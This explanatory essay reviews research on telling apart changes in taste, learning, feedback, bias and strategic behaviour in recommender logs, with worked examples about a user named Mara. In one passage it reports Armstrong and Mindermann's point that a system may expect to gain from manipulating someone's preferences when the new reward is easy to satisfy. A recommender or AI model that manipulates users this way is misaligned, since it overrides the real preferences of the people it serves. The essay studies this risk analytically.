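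These scores suggest that the method detects something about feedback, but they don't validate the corrected ratings, because nobody knows the true ones. Sinha and colleagues set α = 1 for all the real data instead of estimating it, arguing that this value separates observed and corrected ratings most clearly. A population with a strong shared taste and no recommender could produce the same table as one with a weaker taste and feedback. And if promotion gave Mara a lasting liking for crime dramas, the method would treat it as feedback to remove, even though it is now her real preference.

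### When predictions change what they predict

A recommender's forecasts also affect the picks they forecast, an effect known generally as performative prediction. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) give the example of a bank that charges an applicant more interest because its model predicts that she is likely to default, which makes her more likely to default. Their review distinguishes changes in the data that have external causes from changes caused by deploying the model. This resembles the distinction between independent and induced change, except that it concerns the data rather than a hidden preference.

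Retraining doesn't reveal whether users' tastes are drifting or the service's promotion is driving their choices. In the example with genres A and B, the forecast that 82% of users will repeat their last pick is exactly right under both explanations, so new data give the service no reason to revise it. If the service then starts promoting whichever genre the user did not pick last, 82% will still repeat their last pick if tastes are drifting, but only 18% will if promotion is driving their choices.

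Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study when each person's outcome under a different prediction can be identified from a log of people's features, the model's predictions and the outcomes. They prove that it is not identifiable in general if the prediction is a fixed function of the features. People with the same features then always get the same prediction, so a model in which predictions have no effect on outcomes fits the log as well as one in which they do.

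Random variation in the predictions solves the problem for every prediction that had some chance of being made for a given person. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also identify two situations in which a log without randomness is enough.

In one case, the prediction rule is more complicated than the direct effect of the features. Suppose each user has a score x for interest in crime shows, x has a linear direct effect on viewing, and the service gives crime shows a boost of x². If users with scores of 0, 1 and 2 watch 0, 15 and 40 minutes, the only solution is 10 minutes per point of interest and 5 minutes per unit of boost. But if the direct effect of interest can be curved, the same viewing times could also occur if the boost had no effect.

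Sometimes the service makes a discrete decision, such as putting crime titles on top for everyone with a predicted interest above 50%. Users at 49% and 51% are nearly alike but get different screens. If interest affects viewing smoothly, a jump in viewing at the threshold must come from the promotion. Applying that result to a user at 90% requires also assuming that promotion adds the same amount of viewing at every level of interest.

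All these results assume that predictions affect outcomes but leave the distribution of features unchanged. That may be reasonable for a single decision, but in a recommender, outcomes become part of the features used for later predictions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues leave that case for future work. They tested their results on census data with simulated effects of predictions added. When the conditions for identification failed, including the predictions as an input made forecasts under a new model worse.

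### The same problem in control theory

Engineers face this problem in closed-loop identification, where they try to learn how a machine behaves while an automatic controller is running it. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) explains that parameters that are identifiable without the controller may not be identifiable with it. Whether they are depends on what the engineer already knows about the system and the controller, and on whether something other than the controller also varies the inputs.

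A simple version applies to Mara. Let y be how far her liking for crime is above its usual level, and let u be the amount of promotion:

y tomorrow = a × (y today) + b × (u today) + random noise

The service sets u = 0.5y. Tomorrow's liking is then (a + 0.5b) times today's, plus noise. If this factor is estimated at 0.9, her liking may persist by itself (a = 0.9, b = 0), or promotion may contribute a third of the factor (a = 0.6, b = 0.6). An analyst could not tell these two cases apart even if they observed her liking directly and knew the service's rule exactly.

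Feedback also makes a system's input correlate with the disturbances to its output, as *Identification in Dynamic Networks* (2017) describes. This is the engineering counterpart of confounding. When the sister's novels raise Mara's interest in crime, the service promotes more crime dramas, so the promotion is correlated with the novels in the data.

The standard solution is to add a signal from outside the loop. If the service adds random amounts to u, the analyst can see how Mara's liking responds to them and estimate b separately from a. In *Identifiability of linear dynamic networks* (2016), adding such signals makes an otherwise ambiguous feedback network identifiable. The method in *Closed-Loop Identification of Periodically Time-Varying Systems via Cyclic Reformulation* (2026) handles systems that change in a repeating cycle, but it still requires a designed signal, such as white noise,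 that is uncorrelated with the system's noise.

A sufficiently complicated controller can also help. *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019) cites a general finding that accurate identification needs feedback of sufficiently high order, which roughly means that it uses enough of the past. If the service based today's promotion on yesterday's liking, the data would give separate coefficients for today's liking (a) and yesterday's (0.5b). As with the x² boost, this depends on an assumption about the person, because the ambiguity returns if her liking has a two-day memory of its own.

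Changing the rule provides another equation. Suppose the service switches from u = 0.5y to u = 0.25y, and the factor falls from 0.9 to 0.75. If neither a nor b changed at the switch, both must be 0.6.

### The price of random slots

A recommender can create outside variation by filling a small share of its slots at random and recording which ones. Randomising everything would remove the feedback, but Krauth and colleagues consider the loss of quality unacceptable. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that firms may avoid randomising because they worry about users' welfare or the value of their product, and that regulation prevents lenders from assigning interest rates at random.

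The amount of data needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose that putting crime on top raises the share of users who pick it from 50% to 52%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the analyst needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 / 0.02² ≈ 9,800

randomised slots per arm. That makes 19,600 in total, or 392,000 logged slots if the service randomises 5% of them. An effect of one point would take four times as many.

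This calculation assumes a single test with arms of equal size and randomised slots that are typical of the rest. It also treats slots as independent, which matters most when the service randomly assigns each user to an arm and keeps her there for weeks, because her picks then partly repeat the same information. In the fixed-taste population, two picks by the same user have a correlation of 0.64, so 20 slots per user would multiply the required number of slots by 1 + 19 × 0.64, or about 13. Each arm would then need about 129,000 slots, from roughly 6,400 users.

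The 392,000 slots are also only enough to detect an effect on the immediate pick, which might just reflect a habit of clicking on whatever comes first. To look for a change in taste, the analyst needs a later pick from a slate that doesn't depend on the first exposure. Most later slates do, because the service reacts to the first pick. If the service randomises 5% of slots independently, the first and later slots are both random in only 0.25% of pairs, so finding 19,600 suitable pairs takes about 7.8 million logged pairs.

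Even these pairs measure only the effect of one unusual exposure on people who otherwise see what the service normally shows them. If the effect of promotion builds up over weeks, the analyst has to extrapolate from single slots or run an experiment in which some users get a different policy throughout.

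## Can learning about fixed tastes be told from a change of taste?

A randomised slot can show that promoting a crime drama makes Mara more likely to pick one a month later, but not why. The promotion may have given her a taste for crime dramas (induced change), or the episode may have taught her that she would always have enjoyed them (revelation).

### Why a learner's estimate has no predictable direction

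Let ũ be how much more Mara would enjoy a Scandinavian crime series than a comedy she knows well. It is fixed, but she doesn't know it, so she chooses by her estimate m_t, the average value of ũ given everything she knows at time t. If she learns correctly, then

E[m_{t+1} | what she knows at t] = m_t

Her estimate may go up or down tomorrow, but the possible changes average out to zero, because tomorrow's estimate is an average of ũ, and averaging it over everything she might learn by then gives the average of ũ given what she knows today. If she expected the next episode to raise her estimate on average, she should raise it now. A quantity with this property is called a martingale.

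An observer with no more information than Mara can't predict the direction either, but a recommender often has more. If a million similar subscribers loved the series, the recommender can predict that her estimate will rise, even though her taste is fixed and she can't predict the rise herself. The condition also fails if she learns in a biased way, or if newcomers to the genre are too pessimistic on average.

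Suppose Mara's uncertainty about ũ has a variance of 1, and each episode gives her an experience x equal to ũ plus random noise, also with a variance of 1. With normal distributions, Bayes' rule gives

m_n = m_{n−1} + (x_n − m_{n−1}) / (n + 1)

The first episode gets a weight of 1/2, the second 1/3 and the third 1/4. If she starts at 0 and each of three episodes is worth 2 to her, her estimate rises to 1, then 1.33, then 1.5. This looks like a growing taste, but after the first episode she expected the second to be worth 1, and it could just as easily have been worth 0, which would have lowered her estimate to 0.67.

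Now suppose her taste itself changes between episodes by a random step with variance 0.5, equally likely to go in either direction. Each episode halves her uncertainty from 1 to 0.5, and the next step raises it back to 1. She therefore gives every new experience a weight of 1/2, however many episodes she has seen.

| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the new experience, fixed taste | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/11 |
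| Weight on the new experience, wandering taste | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Variance of the change in her estimate, fixed taste | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Variance of the change in her estimate, wandering taste | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The variances in the third row add up to at most 1, her initial uncertainty, if her taste is fixed, but their sum has no limit if her taste wanders. A steady push, such as the 0.05 a week that promotion added in the first section, breaks the martingale condition because its direction is predictable. A wandering taste satisfies the condition, so the condition alone can't distinguish learning from a change of taste.

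The shrinking weights don't fully separate learning from a change of taste either, because they depend on every episode being equally informative. Suppose the log ends in December, and Mara always knows her current taste, which drifts with no preferred direction. Her taste in any week is then the best forecast of her December taste. A learner who had that December taste all year, and learned the same amount about it every week, would make the same picks. The two explanations are therefore observationally equivalent on a log of any fixed length.

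Picks are also harder to interpret than estimates. Suppose every subscriber starts with an estimate of −0.5 and picks whichever genre has the higher estimate, so nobody picks crime. The service then autoplays one crime episode for everyone. If their initial estimates were right on average, the new ones spread out around −0.5 with a variance of 0.5. The share of subscribers who pick crime rises from 0 to 24%, although the average estimate hasn't moved and nobody's taste has changed.

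### What choices from different menus can test

Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, worked out what an analyst can test without assuming any particular form for tastes or noise. The analyst sees what share of a large population picks each option from each menu, after every possible history of menus and picks. In the model, people always pick what they value most, and their values may change in any way over time, but past picks do not affect those values, so there is no true state dependence.

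This leads to a testable restriction called contraction history independence. Suppose 60% of subscribers pick crime and 40% pick comedy from a two-title slate. An identical population sees the same slate plus a documentary, and 60% pick crime, 25% comedy and 15% the documentary. An extra option can only draw people away from crime, and the crime share did not fall, so the same kinds of people picked crime in both populations. If both groups of crime pickers see the same slate the next day, they must make the same choices.

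If people who chose a crime drama from a menu that also listed a documentary were more likely to choose a documentary the next day than those whose menu didn't list one, then seeing it listed would have affected them. No model in which values change independently of the menu could fit that result. A service can run this test by adding a title to menus at random. The result would not show whether seeing the title changed people's taste or just told them that the documentary existed. The test also can't detect a habit formed by watching, because both groups watched a crime drama.

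A second restriction, linear history independence, deals with a gap in the data that arises because people's past choices often determine which menus they face later. In an example from Frick and colleagues, parents who choose school 1 can then choose between care at home, a private after-school centre and the school's basic programme. Parents who choose school 2 have only the first two options. The private centre is chosen by 30% of parents at school 1 and 20% at school 2. The extra option seems to have made the centre more popular, which the ordinary one-period model rules out, but the two schools may attract different parents.

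The analyst can use an admissions lottery to learn how school 1 parents would choose without the basic programme. Applicants who lose the lottery go to school 2 and choose from the shorter menu. The restriction implies that the answer does not depend on the odds of the lottery. Together with a continuity condition and the existing axioms for a single period, these two restrictions characterise the model.

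A lottery can also test whether watching something changes people. Suppose subscribers who ask for a crime drama have an even chance of getting a comedy instead. Those who get the drama and those who get the comedy had the same tastes beforehand, so in this model they must choose alike from the same options a week later. If they don't, what they watched affected their choices. The effect could be a habit or something they learned from watching, and Frick and colleagues leave both to an extension of their model.

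Even if the data pass all these tests, values may have changed either because people were learning or because their tastes changed. Frick and colleagues show that, for repeated choices from simple menus, learning about a fixed taste corresponds to consumption inertia, meaning that some of the people who picked comedy over crime pick it again. This follows from the martingale condition. If Mara's estimate favours comedy today, her possible estimates tomorrow can't all favour crime, because they have to average to today's.

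That requirement is weak. Suppose everyone values comedy 1 unit above crime today. Tomorrow, 90% value crime 1 unit above comedy, and the other 10% value comedy 19 units above crime. The average still favours comedy by 1 unit, so people could be learning about fixed tastes even though 90% of them switched.

Persistent tastes correspond to a different pattern, called consumption persistence. People who picked comedy last time are more likely to pick it now than people who picked crime last time. The brand choices that Frick and colleagues use as an illustration show both patterns, so we cannot tell from those choices alone which explanation is right.

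Choices made in advance provide a sharper test. A learner's current estimate of her tastes is also her best forecast of what she will estimate next month. If she would rather watch crime than comedy tonight, she should also choose crime when she must commit now to one for next month. Someone who expects to get tired of crime may choose differently. Frick and colleagues use a stationarity condition based on this idea to characterise learning in their full model. In that model, the discount factor is also identifiable if people are learning, but not if their tastes may evolve more generally. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (2018) uses three axioms to single out gradual learning about a fixed taste, including one on stationary preferences.

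But this test depends on what Mara expects. If promotion will change her taste and she doesn't expect it to, she will make the same choice for tonight and for next month, just as a learner would.

Standard empirical models can also misrepresent learners. Someone who expects to learn something useful should not decide early if waiting has no drawback. But many dynamic discrete choice models add a separate random shock to every action, including waiting. Frick and colleagues show that people in such models can choose early more often than not, even when waiting is informative and has no drawback. In one simple stopping problem, fitting such a model to people without those shocks overestimates the discount factor.

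*Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior* (2023) characterises a similar model for choices from menus or budgets. The model does not restrict the form of utility, its correlation over time or the differences between people, so choices that pass its test could reflect either learning or changing tastes. All of these approaches get their power from variation in the options people face, and a service that always shows the same slate after the same history provides very little.

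### A claimed signature of feedback

In the single-author preprint *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences*, Pramanik (2026) claims a stronger result for preferences that respond to behaviour. In this model, an observer infers the distribution of people's preferences from what they do. The inferred distribution then affects how much people value the options, how their preferences develop, or both. A recommender that promotes items based on the preferences it infers could work this way. According to the main theorem, no dynamic random utility model can produce the choices that result from such feedback.

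This does not conflict with the second section, where tastes that drifted on their own produced exactly the same log as promotion. It would if it held for ordinary logs, but Pramanik's definition of feedback takes the actual and inferred distributions of preferences as separate inputs. Feedback exists if changing only the inferred distribution would change people's choices, either immediately or by changing their later preferences.

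The proof includes choices made when the two distributions change separately in the observable data. But the paper's formula for observed choices sets the distributions equal, because on any actual path the inferred distribution is the correct one given the record. The log therefore contains no choices made when one distribution changes without the other.

For example, suppose 60% of subscribers prefer crime, and a popularity chart correctly shows this. Half the subscribers follow their own taste, and the other half copy the chart, picking crime with a probability equal to the share shown. Overall, 60% pick crime, the same share as if nobody looked at the chart. To detect the copying, someone would have to publish a false chart. If it showed 80%, then 70% of subscribers would pick crime, compared with 60% if nobody copied.

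The proof also covers fewer alternatives to feedback than the theorem suggests. Pramanik first describes exogenous utilities as having arbitrary dependence over time, but the proof covers only models with the same structure in which the inferred distribution has no effect. If arbitrary dependence is allowed, de Paula and Tamer's construction for predetermined choices would give an exogenous model that produces the same choices.

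So the theorem describes, at most, what an experiment could reveal by giving a service or its users randomly altered estimates of preferences. It is not evidence that an analyst can detect feedback in a log. The wandering taste above is a genuine change in preference that satisfies the martingale condition, which contradicts Pramanik's further claim that the condition distinguishes such changes from changes in beliefs.

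### Testing people who already know the product

Advertising research offers a more practical way to separate information from taste. Ackerberg (2001), in *Empirically Distinguishing Informative and Prestige Effects of Advertising*, argued that informative adverts should mainly affect people who have never tried a brand, because people who have tried it already know what it is like. He argued that adverts that give the brand prestige or an attractive image should affect both groups.

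Suppose an advert raises the probability of buying a brand by 5 percentage points among people who have never tried it and by 2 points among those who have. If experienced buyers have nothing left to learn, and the image effect is the same in both groups, then 2 of the 5 points among newcomers come from image and 3 come from information.

Ackerberg applied this argument to purchases of a newly introduced yogurt. In slides with the same title as Ackerberg's paper, Adamopoulos identifies the yogurt as Yoplait 150 and says the data cover 2,000 households in two markets from 1986 to 1988. The records included purchases, weekly prices and each household's exposure to television adverts. Ackerberg found that the adverts mainly affected households that had never tried the brand, which suggests that they worked by providing information.

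*Advertising, learning, and consumer choice in experience good markets* (Ackerberg, 2003) estimated a learning model that allowed for both kinds of effect, using household data on grocery purchases and advert exposures. It again found that advertising mainly informed people.

One objection is that experienced buyers can still learn. In the Bayesian example, suppose that an advert is as informative as eating one pot of yogurt. Someone who has never tried the brand gives the advert a weight of 1/2, someone who has tried it once gives it 1/3, and someone who has tried it ten times gives it 1/12. A purely informative advert would then shift one-time buyers' estimates two-thirds as much as newcomers', if it differed from both groups' prior estimates by the same amount. An analyst who treated one-time buyers as fully informed would mistake this shift for an image effect.

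Sorting buyers by how often they have bought the brand helps distinguish learning from a change of taste. Adamopoulos notes that people who have consumed it more often should know more about it and respond less to its adverts. If an advert only provides information about the product's fixed qualities, its effect should fall towards zero as people buy more. An effect that levels off above zero would suggest a change of taste, provided the advert wasn't just reminding people to buy or announcing a new recipe.

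Ackerberg's comparison can also misclassify a change of taste as learning. Newcomers may have more malleable tastes than regular buyers, so an advert could create a new liking only in newcomers, which the comparison would attribute to information. The two groups also differ in other ways. People who have tried a brand probably liked it more to begin with, and regular buyers may have little room to buy more.

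A streaming service could run the same comparison by randomly promoting crime dramas to subscribers who have seen thirty of them and subscribers who have seen none. Later, both groups would pick from slates chosen independently of the promotion. If the promotion changed the experienced group's picks, learning about the genre would be a less convincing explanation. Those subscribers could still be learning about particular titles, so the later slates would ideally contain crime dramas they already know.

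### Asking people what they expect to enjoy

Surveys can measure a person's estimate more directly. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, ran a field experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't stream them. They took the 750 films with the highest predicted ratings for each user, leaving out films the user had already watched. They sorted these into groups of three with adjacent ranks and randomly assigned one film from each group to each of three sets:

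- Films in the control set did not appear in the belief survey or among the site's recommendations.
- Films in the exposure-only set could appear in the survey but not among the recommendations.
- Films in the recommendation set could appear in both.

The survey showed users the titles and posters of ten films at a time. If they hadn't seen a film, they predicted their rating on a ten-point scale and said how certain they were. This drew their attention to the film without recommending it. The eight "top picks" on the site, which came only from the recommendation set, also showed the site's predicted rating for each film.

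The researchers invited 4,572 users and based their main analysis on the 1,006 who completed at least one survey and stayed in the study for at least a week. Over about six months, they used ratings and questions about recent viewing to track which films users watched, because the site can't observe this directly.

| | Control | Exposure only | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of watching a film | 1.2% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
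| Probability of visiting its details page | 1.2% | 1.2% | 5.7% |

Drawing attention to a film therefore added 0.2 percentage points, and recommending it added another 1.6. Users were about twice as likely to watch a recommended film as one in the exposure-only set.

The survey answers help explain the difference. Users were more likely to watch a film if they expected to like it and were more certain about it. A recommendation made uncertain users more certain and moved their expected rating towards the site's prediction, but it had little scope to do so when users were already sure. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Goncalves and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the paper, reports that beliefs drove viewing particularly among less experienced consumers, which resembles the pattern in Ackerberg's yogurt data.

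The study also found that the ratings users expected to give were equal, on average, to the ratings they gave after watching. The martingale condition predicts this for people who learn correctly about a fixed taste. The gap between the two ratings was larger when users had said they were less certain.

An increase in viewing after a recommendation is therefore weak evidence of a change in taste. Most of the increase in this experiment was beyond the effect of simple exposure, and the changes in users' beliefs suggest that information accounts for at least part of it. The exact share is less clear, because items among the top picks may also have been shown more prominently or more often than items in the survey.

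Learning can also make it look as though someone's taste for a whole genre has changed. Aridor and colleagues found that users had similar beliefs about similar films. They also found some evidence that watching one film affected beliefs about others like it, but no such spillover from recommendations alone. If Mara enjoys one Scandinavian crime series, she may raise her estimate of how much she would enjoy ten others. Her crime share would then rise for months after a single promotion, although she would have enjoyed all eleven just as much in January.

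The experiment did not test whether recommendations change tastes, because its model assumes that each user's enjoyment of each film is fixed. An expected rating alone can't settle the question, because Mara would also expect to enjoy the next crime drama more if promotion had given her a liking for the genre. The direction of the change is more informative. When the site predicts a lower rating than she does, learning this should lower her expected rating, while a promotion that only created liking would raise it.

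The survey data have other limits. The researchers didn't pay users for accurate answers, and could measure beliefs after a recommendation only if the user hadn't already watched the film. The study also included only fairly active users, who had rated between 100 and 3,000 films. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for collecting such beliefs and lists selective responses and limited coverage of the catalogue as problems.

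A survey could look for changes in taste more directly by also asking about films people have already seen. Before a random promotion of crime dramas, Mara would rate several she knows well and say how much she expects to enjoy several she hasn't seen. She would answer the same questions a few months later. If she had only learned about unfamiliar titles, her expected ratings would change, but her ratings of the familiar ones should stay about the same. If she had acquired a taste for crime dramas, both sets of ratings should rise. The comparison requires her to remember the familiar films well and to use the rating scale the same way both times.

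## What if the rule that turns preferences into choices is also unknown?

Mara's choices can also change because she pays less attention to the options, even if her tastes and knowledge stay the same. Suppose that in January she reads the whole screen before picking, and plays a crime drama one time in three. By June, a new job leaves her so tired on half of her evenings that she plays whatever is on top, which is always a crime drama. On the other evenings she chooses as before. She now plays crime dramas 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3 of the time, the same rise as in the original story.

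A change in the choice rule is therefore a fourth explanation of drift. A new bias, or a new strategy for influencing the service, could produce the same drift. An analyst who suspects tiredness can test for it by putting a comedy on top, which would cut the crime share to 1/6 if tiredness were the cause. But the possible habits are endless, and the analyst can test only for those they think of.

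### Any preference fits any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as two hidden parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives the value of each action in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The paper assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data could not help.

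Their Theorem 1 says that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof is trivial, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. If Mara always plays crime dramas, for example, all of these descriptions fit:

- She likes crime dramas best and picks what she likes best.
- She likes crime dramas least and picks what she likes least.
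- She has no preferences and plays crime dramas anyway.

Watching Mara in new environments resolved some of the ambiguities in the third section, but it doesn't help here because each description already accounts for her choices in every environment.

Two of these descriptions sound absurd, but choosing the simplest description would not reliably rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour can generate it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. A program that generates the behaviour needs only a few more lines to add that Mara has no preferences, so that pair is about as simple as a pair can be. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds very little, so the description in which Mara wants the opposite of everything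 she really wants is about as simple as the true one.

A description that most people would find reasonable is probably more complex, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For instance, irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim about complexity as a conjecture. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since a language could be designed to make the right answer the shortest program.

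An appendix applies the argument to manipulation. Suppose a system manipulates someone into new behaviour. Her reward may have changed, so that she now rationally pursues the new one, or it may have stayed the same and she no longer acts on it. Both explanations fit everything she does, but only in the first has the system changed her preferences.

The choice between them affects what the system should do. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system may expect to gain from manipulating her even if it gives the first description only a small probability. This can happen if the new reward is very easy to satisfy and pursuing it sacrifices little of the old one.

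### What can fill the gap

People judge what others want all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone cannot supply them. They hope that a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, will be sufficient to infer preferences.

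Detecting a change in preference doesn't require a full theory of rationality. If Mara's planner is the same in June as in January, and she behaves differently in the same situations, her reward must have changed, because one planner can't turn the same reward into two patterns of behaviour. This holds even if the analyst knows nothing else about the planner. But it doesn't show the direction of the change, and the analyst can't confirm from the log that the planner stayed the same.

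Another approach is to assume that the person has one of a few known biases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work from 2015 in which Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman inferred preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a more flexible method that starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit a person's systematic mistakes. Both approaches depend on the person's real planner being among, or close to, those the researchers allow.

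In an example from the same paper, Alice has a strong poker hand that only one unlikely hand would beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She stays in. Her decision fits two exactly opposite rewards. She may want to win and be judging by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and be judging by his confidence. Other kinds of data may also help tell such rewards apart.

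If Alice were a computer program, one could read the code to see whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour, provided one knew what the variables stood for. Nobody knows how to read a human brain that way. A survey answer is easier to get, but it is also behaviour, so interpreting it requires an assumption about how people answer.

### A biased user who looks unbiased

An ordinary bias can cause the same problem as the extreme planners in the impossibility proof. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly picks from a set of options, each with a fixed chance of success. For Mara, a success could be an evening she enjoys. She has beliefs about each option's success rate and updates them by Bayes' rule. Each evening she draws one plausible success rate per option from her beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw, a method called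 Thompson sampling. The observer sees her picks but not whether she enjoyed the evenings.

Under the paper's static bias, she perceives a real success as a success with probability u and a failure as a success with probability v, regardless of what she expected. The table shows the case where u = 0.9 and v = 0.3.

| | Crime drama | Comedy |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Successes she recognises | 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72 | 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36 |
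| Failures she takes for successes | 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.06 | 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.18 |
| Perceived success rate | 0.78 | 0.54 |

Suppose a second user is unbiased and has true success rates of 0.78 and 0.54. According to Theorem 4.3, if the two users start with the same beliefs, any given sequence of picks, of any length, has the same probability for both. Their first picks have the same probabilities because their beliefs match. They then perceive a success with the same probability, so their beliefs continue to match, and the argument repeats for every later pick. A method that uses only the picks therefore can't do better than guessing at telling the two users apart.

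The observer therefore can't tell whether crime succeeds 40 percentage points more often than comedy or only 24. With a different bias, the observer might not even be able to tell which succeeds more often. If u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, Mara perceives rates of 0.40 for crime and 0.60 for comedy, and would come to favour the one she enjoys less.

Partial knowledge of the bias helps a lot. An observer who knew u and v and had worked out the perceived rates could recover the true rates as (perceived rate − v)/(u − v). Knowing only that u is larger than v would be enough to recover the order of the true rates.

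By the same reasoning, a bias that starts partway through the log can look exactly like a change in taste. Suppose Mara is unbiased until March and then acquires the bias in the table. Her picks have the same distribution as those of an unbiased user who, in March, goes from enjoying 40% of her comedies to enjoying 54%, and from enjoying 80% of her crime dramas to enjoying 78%.

In simulations of the static bias, classifiers that saw only the picks were right about 50% of the time, even when trained on 800 picks per user and 10,000 users of each type. An observer who saw the real outcomes could tell the users apart. Biechy and colleagues suggest that data from many users in the same environment might reveal the true success rates. This would work better for restaurants that close without notice than for crime dramas, because whether Mara enjoyed an episode depends on her own tastes.

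### Exposing a bias by forcing failures

Unlike static bias, confirmation bias depends on what the user expects. In the paper's version, the user notices every success but notices a failure with a probability of at most C(1 − expected success rate)^p, where C is positive and p is greater than 1. With C = 1 and p = 2, someone who expects an option to succeed half the time notices at most 25% of its failures, and someone who expects it to succeed 90% of the time notices at most 1%.

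Such a user can get stuck on a bad option. Biechy and colleagues simulated four options with success rates of 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and users who started out optimistic about the first. Of 4,000 biased users, 1,824 became locked into that option. Compared with always picking the best option, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased users by round 1,000.

An observer can expose this bias by picking an option the user trusts and making it fail repeatedly. Suppose she starts with the belief she would have after seeing five successes and one failure, so she expects a success rate of 5/6, or 83%. After 16 more failures, an unbiased user expects 5/22, or 23%. A biased user who has perceived every one of those failures as a success expects 21/22, or 95%. If she chooses the option again, the observer concludes that she is biased.

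Theorem 5.2 guarantees that a finite number of forced failures will bring the error rate below a chosen level δ if a bound on the biased user's chance of ever noticing one of those failures is at most δ/6. This requires her to be very confident in the option, very biased, or both.

In the main simulation, the observer also forced the user to keep picking the failing option, and reached 95% accuracy after about 16 rounds, compared with a theoretical guarantee of 260. In a gentler version, the observer waited for the user to pick the option herself. This took 27 rounds, but an unbiased user had only 9.6 forced failures on average, because she soon gave up on the option.

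However, the bias in that simulation was extreme. At 83% confidence, the user noticed one in 3,600 failures. When the bias was weaker and she initially noticed about 8% of failures, the forced version took 18 rounds and the gentler one took 34. When she initially noticed 11%, the forced version took 24 rounds and the gentler one did not reach 95% accuracy within 600 rounds.

The test can also fail completely for a static bias. If v = 0, the user never takes a failure for a success, so forced failures affect her beliefs just as they affect an unbiased user's. Biechy and colleagues prove that the two users remain indistinguishable. If v is above zero, their picks can differ. With v = 0.3, Mara would take about 5 of the 16 forced failures for successes and end up expecting a success rate of about 45%, while an unbiased user would expect 23%. The paper doesn't work out how much such a difference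 would reveal. It leaves open which interventions would identify this kind of static bias and whether confirmation bias can be identified from picks alone.

Biechy and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B, a small language model, as the observer. Given only picks, it classified 49% to 51% of users correctly for static bias. For confirmation bias, when it was also given a record of the forced failures, its accuracy rose to 68% with forced picks and 55% with the gentler version. Its confidence scores were more informative. At best, a randomly chosen biased user had a 92% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen unbiased one.

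In another experiment, the model played the user. After reading a track record that made it about 83% confident, it reported 35% of failures as successes and reported all real successes correctly. The published fit predicts that only about 12% of failures would be misreported at that confidence level, although the paper says the results closely agree with its definition of confirmation bias. Even at 95% confidence, the highest level tested, the fit doesn't imply the near-total misreporting of failures that the identification theorem relies on.

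None of these experiments involved people. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that the test's 16 failures in a row could frustrate users, destroy their trust or drive them away, and say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. By the end of the test, the service would have led an unbiased Mara to believe, falsely, that she enjoys crime dramas 23% of the time. The service also can't make her dislike a good episode, so it would have to keep giving her bad ones. If she stopped watching out of annoyance, the decision rule would classify her as unbiased.

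### Choosing in order to steer the system

In the third section, Mara sometimes played crime dramas to get a better screen the next day. Whether she does this depends on what she believes about the service's policy, so reading an article about how the service works could change her picks without changing her tastes.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people act on such beliefs. They recruited 750 people to listen to songs on a custom music player and analysed the behaviour of 657. Everyone had two five-minute sessions with songs chosen at random, regardless of their behaviour.

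The researchers told a random half of the participants that they would receive personalised recommendations at the end, and told the others that the study was about the musical tastes of the general population. Before the second session, they also randomly split participants into three groups. They told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the third a description with no new information.

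Participants who were told that likes and dislikes mattered rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who were told that listening time mattered. On average, participants who were promised recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who were not, skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. Because assignment was random, differences in taste are unlikely to explain these results.

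Some participants may have done what the instructions seemed to ask for. Cen and colleagues argue that this can't explain everything, because people who were told about listening time rated fewer songs than those who were told nothing new, even though their instructions didn't mention ratings. The promise of recommendations also changed behaviour without suggesting any particular action. But if people were steering the algorithm, the description of the algorithm should have mattered more to those who expected recommendations, and Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence that it did. They call this surprising, and suggest that people already assume ratings matter most.

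In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described steering the algorithms they use in daily life. That figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers and its results varied a lot between runs. One participant had given a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they loved the band and wanted to hear similar ones. An analyst who took that rating at face value would wrongly conclude that the participant liked the song.

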